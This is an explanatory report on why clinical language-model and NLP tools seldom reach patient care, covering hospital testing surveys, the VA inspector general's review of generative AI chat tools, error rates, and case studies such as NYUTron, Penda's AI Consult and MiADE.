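Only about half of hospitals responded to the 2023 survey, and a hospital could count a quick check of 50 records as an evaluation. Smaller, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to report local testing. Hospitals with fewer resources arguably most need to test. Paige Nong, who led an analysis of the survey, said in the University of Minnesota's *Research Brief* that these hospitals buy products "off the shelf" that may not suit local patients.

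Neither survey gives a national figure for how many hospitals test LLMs on their own patients' notes, but the 2025 survey shows that the need for such testing has grown quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 77% of hospitals used generative AI, up from 32% a year earlier. About 42% used it to write messages to patients and 34% to write discharge summaries.

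### Chat tools at Veterans Affairs

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national health system for veterans, gave its staff two general chat tools that they could use with patient information: VA GPT, which it built itself, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. In January 2026, its inspector general warned in *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* that the health system had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI.

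The full report, VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June. It describes an internal app where staff shared 135 prompts, or instructions for the tools. Of these, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing notes and 17 for summarising records. The VA could not measure how widely staff used the tools for such work.

The VA had classed its ambient scribe as high-impact, so it had to test the scribe before launch and monitor it afterwards. It did not apply these requirements to the chat tools, although staff used those tools for similar work. VA leaders compared the tools to search engines and stressed that users were responsible for what they did with the output. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that staff can copy into a patient's record.

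The inspectors searched the system where staff report medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is very weak evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI and the VA had no way to tell which notes staff had written with it. If a chat tool left a drug out of a summary and the patient missed a dose, staff would probably report it as a medication error.

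The report also cites Asgari and colleagues' study of LLM-written clinical text, which found an invention rate of 1.5% and an omission rate of 3.5%. The researchers judged 44% of the inventions and 17% of the omissions to be major, so major inventions (0.7%) and major omissions (0.6%) were about equally common. Reviewers should look as hard for inventions as for omissions, even though omissions may be more frequent, as BRIE found.

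Copilot Chat could not search the web during the review, but the VA later reported that web search was on. Staff may now get different answers to the same prompts, and a hospital that recorded only the name of the LLM would not know why.

The VA accepted the inspectors' three recommendations, one of them only in principle. By April 2027, it plans to define acceptable clinical uses, consider applying the scribe's safeguards to the chat tools and add AI to its safety programmes. Other hospitals can now report AI errors to ECRI, an outside patient-safety organisation that opened its reporting network to them in August (Taylor 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). These reports can reveal new kinds of error, but they can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many errors staff failed to notice or report.

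### Can monitoring replace a trial before launch?

Monitoring has some advantages over a trial. It covers the current version of the tool, includes the questions staff actually ask, and continues as long as the tool is in use. It can also find rare problems that a trial of a few hundred patients would miss. For a low-risk tool that changes every few months, a large trial before each launch would make little sense.

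Monitoring finds errors only after staff have received them. If 2% of answers contain a serious error and staff ask 10,000 questions a month, they will receive about 200 such answers before the first monthly review. Testing the model on 300 stored questions before launch would almost certainly reveal at least one serious error. This test is much cheaper than a trial, and the hospital needs the stored questions anyway to test later updates.

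Stored questions and routine monitoring can't show whether patients do better with the tool. Good results on one measure also don't guarantee good results on another. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of generative AI in hospital paperwork and messaging and found that perceived workload, measured time savings, use of the tools, safety and later outcomes did not consistently improve together.

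Monitoring also needs a comparison group. Suppose reviewers find serious errors in 0.5% of discharge summaries that doctors wrote with an LLM. The hospital can't tell whether this is an improvement unless the reviewers also grade summaries that doctors wrote without it. A staggered rollout in random order, like the one in the Wisconsin scribe trial, would provide both kinds of summaries, and most of the extra work would be grading the ones written without the LLM.

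## Why most models stop before patient care

Only a few of the models in the published counts reach a hospital, and they get there by different routes. The table compares five tools from earlier sections with a sixth, MiADE, which reads a doctor's note and suggests diagnosis codes for the patient's record. McErlean, Ross and colleagues tested MiADE in live use at University College London Hospitals (*Clinical evaluation of MiADE*, 2026).

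| Tool | Built by | Data used | Furthest stage of testing | Who paid or supplied staff | What followed the output | What the testing showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYUTron | NYU Langone and NVIDIA | Notes from four NYU hospitals | Non-interventional trial on live discharges | NYU and NVIDIA | No set action | Predictions held up; benefit unknown |
| Wisconsin opioid screener | University and hospital staff | Notes from a Chicago hospital | Live use, compared with earlier years | US National Institutes of Health | Alert with a ready-made consultation order | Few extra consultations; cause of fewer readmissions unclear |
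| AI Consult | Penda Health, with OpenAI's GPT-4o | Notes typed during clinic visits | Randomised trial | OpenAI, then the Gates Foundation | Officer could change tests or treatment | Better notes; no clear gain in health |
| Ambient scribes | Companies such as Microsoft and Abridge | Recorded consultations | Randomised trials | Health systems, as buyers | Clinician edits and signs the note | Some time saved, less exhaustion; health not measured |
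| Stanford chat tool | Stanford, with OpenAI's models | Patients' records | Monitoring after launch | Stanford | Staff read the answer | Users rejected a third of rated answers |
| MiADE | University College London and its hospitals | Hospital notes | Live use, compared with earlier months | The university and hospitals | Clinician could add the suggested codes | Few clinicians used it |

In every case except the scribes, the hospital or clinic that used the tool also helped to build it. That probably matters, but these six tools all reached patient care. To learn what stopped the other models, someone would have to ask the teams that built them.

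Researchers and developers have proposed at least eight reasons. Some of these obstacles have been measured, but they may not be what stopped a particular model.

| Proposed reason | What researchers have measured | What remains expert opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted access to notes | How often authors mention data problems | That it keeps models out of care |
| No defined clinical task | How many papers have one | That having one leads to use |
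| Cost of connecting to record systems | The cost at one hospital | That it deters other hospitals |
| Academic rewards for new methods | Very little | That they draw researchers away from trials |
| Few events, so large samples | The numbers a trial would need | That this discourages teams from starting |
| Unclear liability and approval | Very little | That it delays use |
| Models replaced before a trial ends | Individual trials of ageing versions | That this prevents other trials |
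| Buyers who do not demand evidence | Purchasing rules and dates of adoption | That stricter buyers would get better tests |

### Access to notes

In the 226 cancer studies that Kayira and colleagues reviewed, the most commonly reported limitations were single-institution data (39 studies), limited data (18) and incomplete records (14). The review's abstract describes the same 39 studies as reporting "restricted access to clinical notes", while its table lists the problem as "single institution corpus". These are different problems, since a team may use one hospital's notes because other hospitals refused to share theirs, or because it works there and never asked anyone else.

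Authors also mention such problems inconsistently. Of the 161 studies that used a single institution's records, at most about a quarter listed this as a limitation. Authors list limitations to show readers how far to trust the results, not to explain why no hospital uses the model. A hospital needs only its own notes to run a model on its own wards, so restricted access explains the lack of external validation better than it explains the lack of use.

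*Natural Language Processing in Nursing Practice for Clinical Reasoning and Workflow* lists ethics review and data-use approval among the barriers to studying nurses' notes. Even after a team finishes its work, other researchers can seldom check it. In the cancer review, 128 papers did not say whether anyone else could use the data, and another 37 offered it on reasonable request, which often leads to long negotiations or no reply.

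Chen, Chapman and colleagues (2026) describe these delays in their own project in *Integrating Natural Language Processing in Child and Adolescent Mental Health Services Research*. Their Oxford team wanted to find out how services treat anxiety in autistic children and those with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Although the team used an existing research database with patients' identities masked, it waited longer than expected for access and then ran short of computing power. Four researchers spent four months marking 970 of the 454,127 notes.

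Clinicians had also not recorded treatment outcomes consistently, and sharing more notes would not have supplied the missing information. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the researchers scored 0.967 when marking drug names but only 0.343 when marking outcomes. The second score was uncertain enough that agreement may have been no better than chance.

Building a model inside the hospital avoids some of the access problem. *Natural language processing data services for healthcare providers* says that working within the NHS gave its team easier access to data and to clinicians who can mark notes, though this is the team's own assessment. Kayira and colleagues point to Denmark, where researchers can use de-identified notes in secure national systems. Such access would help researchers test a model at a second hospital, but someone there would still have to want it.

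### A task, and someone who wants it done

In *Practical Considerations for Developing Clinical Natural Language Processing Systems for Population Health* (2023), Tamang, Humbert-Droz and colleagues argue that a system is unlikely to get past the research phase without a clinical need, an incentive to use it and support from the organisation's leaders. Their examples link the system's output to a clinical action. If a note mentions diarrhoea, software could prompt a test for *C. difficile*, a contagious gut infection. If a note mentions a fall, an alert could suggest stopping the patient's sedatives.

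In *Deploying clinical machine learning?*, Lu, Chang and colleagues (2021) report that seven practitioners in Boston gave similar advice. They thought each project needed a "clinical champion", preferably a practising specialist, who could find people to test the model and defend it against competing priorities. They also thought researchers focused on predicting critical illness when doctors would more readily welcome help with routine work. The later spread of ambient scribes fits that view. However, this is expert opinion, and the practitioners had mostly worked on stroke, emergency medicine and radiology rather than clinical text.

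The cases offer some support, since the Wisconsin alert led to a particular service and NYUTron's predictions did not. But a clinical purpose is not enough to get a model into use, since every study in the neurology review had one and few went beyond retrospective development.

Combining health professionals and computer specialists in one team is not enough either. *Clinical Decision Support and Natural Language Processing in Medicine* attributes slow progress partly to a lack of such teams, but the MiADE team had both, and four of its investigators were clinicians at the hospital.

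### MiADE: a useful idea that few clinicians used

Doctors often write a diagnosis in a note without also entering its code, because they have to search for the right one. When a clinician saves a note, MiADE displays its suggestions next to the text, and the clinician can add them with a few clicks or ignore them.

In a survey before the launch, over 85% of the clinicians who answered rated it important to record problems, medicines and allergies in structured form. But of the 85 clinicians who signed up for the study, only 24 used MiADE to get suggestions, and some participants did not know they had it. The average number of clinicians using it each week fell from 5.6 in the first five weeks to 1.4 after that.

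McErlean and colleagues found several reasons. Some of the tool's suggestions were wrong, and clinicians felt that it added time to their paperwork. Those who already entered codes preferred their usual method, while many others did not consider coding a core part of their job. Most of the users on the wards were resident doctors, who change posts every four to six months, so a department could lose the few people who had learned to use the tool.

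The early mistakes may have discouraged clinicians from using MiADE. At first, they accepted 22.6% of its suggestions. Acceptance rose to 73.6% after the team restricted MiADE to diagnoses under a relevant heading in the note, but this change came seven weeks after launch, when weekly use had already dropped.

With statistical adjustment, clinicians recorded 23.7% more diagnoses per outpatient visit after the launch. Judging by the unadjusted figures, MiADE probably wasn't responsible for most of the increase.

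| Outpatient clinicians | Diagnoses per visit before launch | Diagnoses per visit after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Used MiADE (14) | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| Had access but did not use it (26) | 0.60 | 0.81 |

The increase was almost the same in both groups. Joining a study about coding may have reminded everyone to do more of it, or the hospital's habits may have been changing anyway. There was no improvement on the wards.

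Clinicians could easily ignore MiADE, and most did. The Wisconsin alert reappeared until someone acted on it, but clinicians still dismissed it thousands of times. Making the output harder to ignore may not help much if clinicians don't think acting on it is their job.

### The cost of connecting a model

The Wisconsin project has the most detailed budget of the six. Afshar and colleagues attribute $234,300 of the $355,700 start-up cost to staff, $109,800 to storage and computing, and $11,600 to training clinicians to use the alert. Running the system would cost about $159,000 a year at the rate of the first eight months.

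A large hospital could afford that for a tool it wanted, but a research group whose grant ended with the validation paper probably could not. A second model should cost less because it could use the same connection, so a hospital with several projects has an advantage over one with a single promising model.

Lu and colleagues argue that hospitals raise these costs when they buy software without insisting on current data standards. MiADE used such standards to communicate with Epic, but its developers still had little control over how Epic displayed the results, so they had to put a number in front of each diagnosis to make the list appear in the right order.

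NYU tried to make it simpler to connect models to hospital systems. Eric Oermann, NYUTron's senior author, told Healthcare Innovation that a request for a new predictive model often started a process that took several months. Jiang and colleagues attribute part of the gap between research and use to models that need many kinds of coded data, so they designed NYUTron to read only notes. The live version ran on a dedicated server with two graphics cards. NYU had therefore solved the connection problem by 2022. Difficulty connecting a model can keep it out of a hospital, but it can't explain why evidence of benefit is still missing years after NYUTron was deployed.

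### Research careers and funding

Lu and colleagues say that researchers often overlook the clinical setting in favour of high benchmark scores or technical novelty. This is plausible. In the cancer review, 179 of the 226 studies built a new model or retrained an old one, and only 44 used an existing model as it was. But these counts don't show why researchers chose those projects. They may have preferred to invent something, or they may have found that existing models worked badly on their notes.

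Testing a model in patient care takes longer than testing it on stored notes. In Wisconsin, three years passed between the start of work on the connection and the end of the eight-month evaluation. Many doctoral projects last about that long, and the alert could have turned out to make no difference. In the same period, a researcher who needs publications could test several models on stored notes. These sources assert or imply that hiring and grant committees reward testing on stored notes more, but they don't measure whether this is true.

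Development can also use up the time available for testing. When the Oxford team changed its method, for example by replacing a conventional text-extraction model with a language model given instructions, it had to redo finished work. Chen and colleagues regard such changes as normal but report that they were time-consuming.

Trials need funding. UW School of Medicine and Public Health lists four National Institutes of Health grants that supported the Wisconsin work, and the Gates Foundation paid for the Penda trial. In both cases, a funder paid to find out what happened after clinicians received the model's output. Two projects can't prove that funding is decisive, especially since funders may have picked teams that were already likely to succeed.

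### Reasons that explain missing trials better than missing pilots

The Penda trial showed that the need for large samples is a serious obstacle to measuring effects on patients' health. Small effects on care can also be hard to detect. A study would need about 86,000 hospitalisations in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in Wisconsin's addiction consultations from 1.35% to 1.51%. That is nearly five times as many hospitalisations as Wisconsin had in its eight months with the alert.

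But sample size cannot explain why most models never get even a small pilot. Finding out whether clinicians will open an alert doesn't take 86,000 patients. The MiADE team learned from a few dozen users that its tool had a problem, and UCLA compared the time physicians spent on notes in a study of only 238 physicians.

The effect of liability concerns is harder to assess. Lu and colleagues ask who would be responsible when a model causes harm, and Kayira and colleagues think medical device rules and poor integration with clinical work hinder use, but neither paper measures how many projects stop for these reasons. American law exempts many text tools from device rules, so regulatory approval is unlikely to be the main obstacle there, although unclear rules do seem to have delayed scribes in Europe. In London, MiADE passed its hospital's safety review before launch, so a lack of approval did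 not limit its use.

Some models go out of date during testing. *CNS-Obsidian* (2025) describes a three-month randomised comparison at NYU between GPT-4o and the hospital's own neurosurgery model, which handles both images and text. During the trial, the researchers found signs that training their model for longer might improve its knowledge of neurosurgery. They kept the original version to the end, which kept the comparison consistent, but meant the trial tested a model they might already have been able to improve.

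Rapid replacement is a bigger problem for LLMs than it was for older software, which changed more slowly, and it may discourage trials now. But only two of the 226 cancer studies used an LLM, and nearly all the others stopped before patient care too, so rapid replacement can't explain the lack of trials in the previous decade.

### Buyers who do not ask for evidence

Academic models usually stop because no hospital adopts them. Purchasing decisions explain a different failure, in which commercial products can reach patients because hospitals adopt them without a trial. The spread of scribes and Ontario's scoring of bids are good evidence of this second failure. Lu and colleagues also cite a count of 130 FDA-approved medical AI devices, 93 of which had no publicly reported test at more than one site.

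If buyers demanded more evidence, companies would have a reason to pay for it. Academic teams might not benefit, because unlike companies, they can't spread the cost of a trial over many customers.

These obstacles also add up. *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management* suggests that a tool succeeds only when four things fit together: the data and model, the clinicians and their work, the patients, and the health system with its rules. If each model had an even chance on each of the four, independently of the others, only one in 16 would pass them all. These odds are invented, but they show how most models could stop before patient care even if no single obstacle stops most of them.

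The most important reason is probably the lack of a hospital that both wants the output and will pay to find out whether it helps. Wisconsin and Penda met both conditions. NYUTron had a hospital that wanted it but, as far as the published record shows, no completed trial. MiADE had a team to evaluate it, but too few clinicians wanted to use it. Most prototypes seem to have had neither, though the reviews that counted them did not cover this.

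### What large language models change

LLMs make it much easier to build a prototype. In the cancer review, 181 of the 226 studies relied on notes marked by hand. An LLM can often extract the same kind of information from notes when given written instructions and a few examples, without special training for the task.

The Oxford project shows how much work an LLM could save. Its team used 549 marked notes to develop its model and another 148 to test it. With an LLM, the team might have needed few of the 549, but it would still have needed the 148 to check the model's answers against the correct ones.

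| Obstacle | What an LLM changes |
|---|---|
| Marking notes to train a model | Removes much of the work |
| Training a separate model for each task | Often unnecessary for extraction and summaries |
| Marking notes to test a model | Still necessary |
| Access to patients' notes | Still restricted, especially if an outside company runs the LLM |
| Information missing from the record | Still missing |
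| Connecting to the record system | Still necessary |
| Getting clinicians to act on the output | Still necessary |

An important exception to the second row is that general LLMs did much worse than a model trained on the hospital's own data when NYU tested them on predictions such as readmission. An LLM can follow instructions without having learned which patients tend to be readmitted at a particular hospital.

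LLMs can also make false statements, breach privacy, show bias, and drift or become obsolete, according to Kayira and colleagues. MiADE, which matches text to a dictionary with the help of small neural networks, does not invent statements as an LLM can, but it is worse at interpreting unusual wording. A hospital that switches from such a tool to an LLM may gain accuracy but also need to check the output more strictly.

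LLMs save more work in building models than in testing them, so they could lower the share of models that reach a trial. If prototypes increase tenfold and trials only double, that share falls by 80%, even though hospitals have twice as much evidence as before.

### The case for letting most prototypes stop

Most prototypes probably should stop before they reach patients. Testing on stored notes is inexpensive and harms nobody, so it is the right stage to find out that an idea doesn't work. The Oxford model scored an F1 of 0.98 for drug names but only 0.60 for cognitive problems. Its developers say it is not ready for clinical decisions, so stopping it at this stage means the process worked. Hospitals also don't need dozens of models that do the same job.

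On this view, a low rate of use is a problem only if useful models go unused or hospitals use untested ones. The rate does not measure either. Suppose two of every 100 prototypes reach patient care. Hospitals have missed two useful models if only four were good enough, including the two in use, but 28 if 30 were.

There is some evidence that useful models go unused. Twenty-five cancer studies compared a model with the hospital's existing method and reported a benefit, but only one of those models, the Gleason-score software, had a pilot in clinical practice. The other 24 are the most worth following up. Some may not have been good, since their developers did the comparisons in a research setting, and some may have reached a hospital later. But at least one of them probably deserved a pilot.

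Teams can also abandon a model over a fault they could have fixed. The Toronto kidney model needed its images in a different file format, and MiADE needed a stricter filter. If either team had stopped at the first bad result, a count of papers would have included one more failed model, and readers would have had no reason to think it could be fixed.

There is stronger evidence that hospitals use insufficiently tested tools, such as the scribes and the Veterans Affairs chat tools. The argument that attrition is healthy holds only if a model has to pass a test before it goes further, so it does not cover these products.

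If researchers published their reasons for stopping, readers could more easily judge the remaining models. The reviews record a model dropped for producing too many false alerts the same way as one dropped because the grant ended, as never having reached patient care, but only the false alerts are a good reason to stop.
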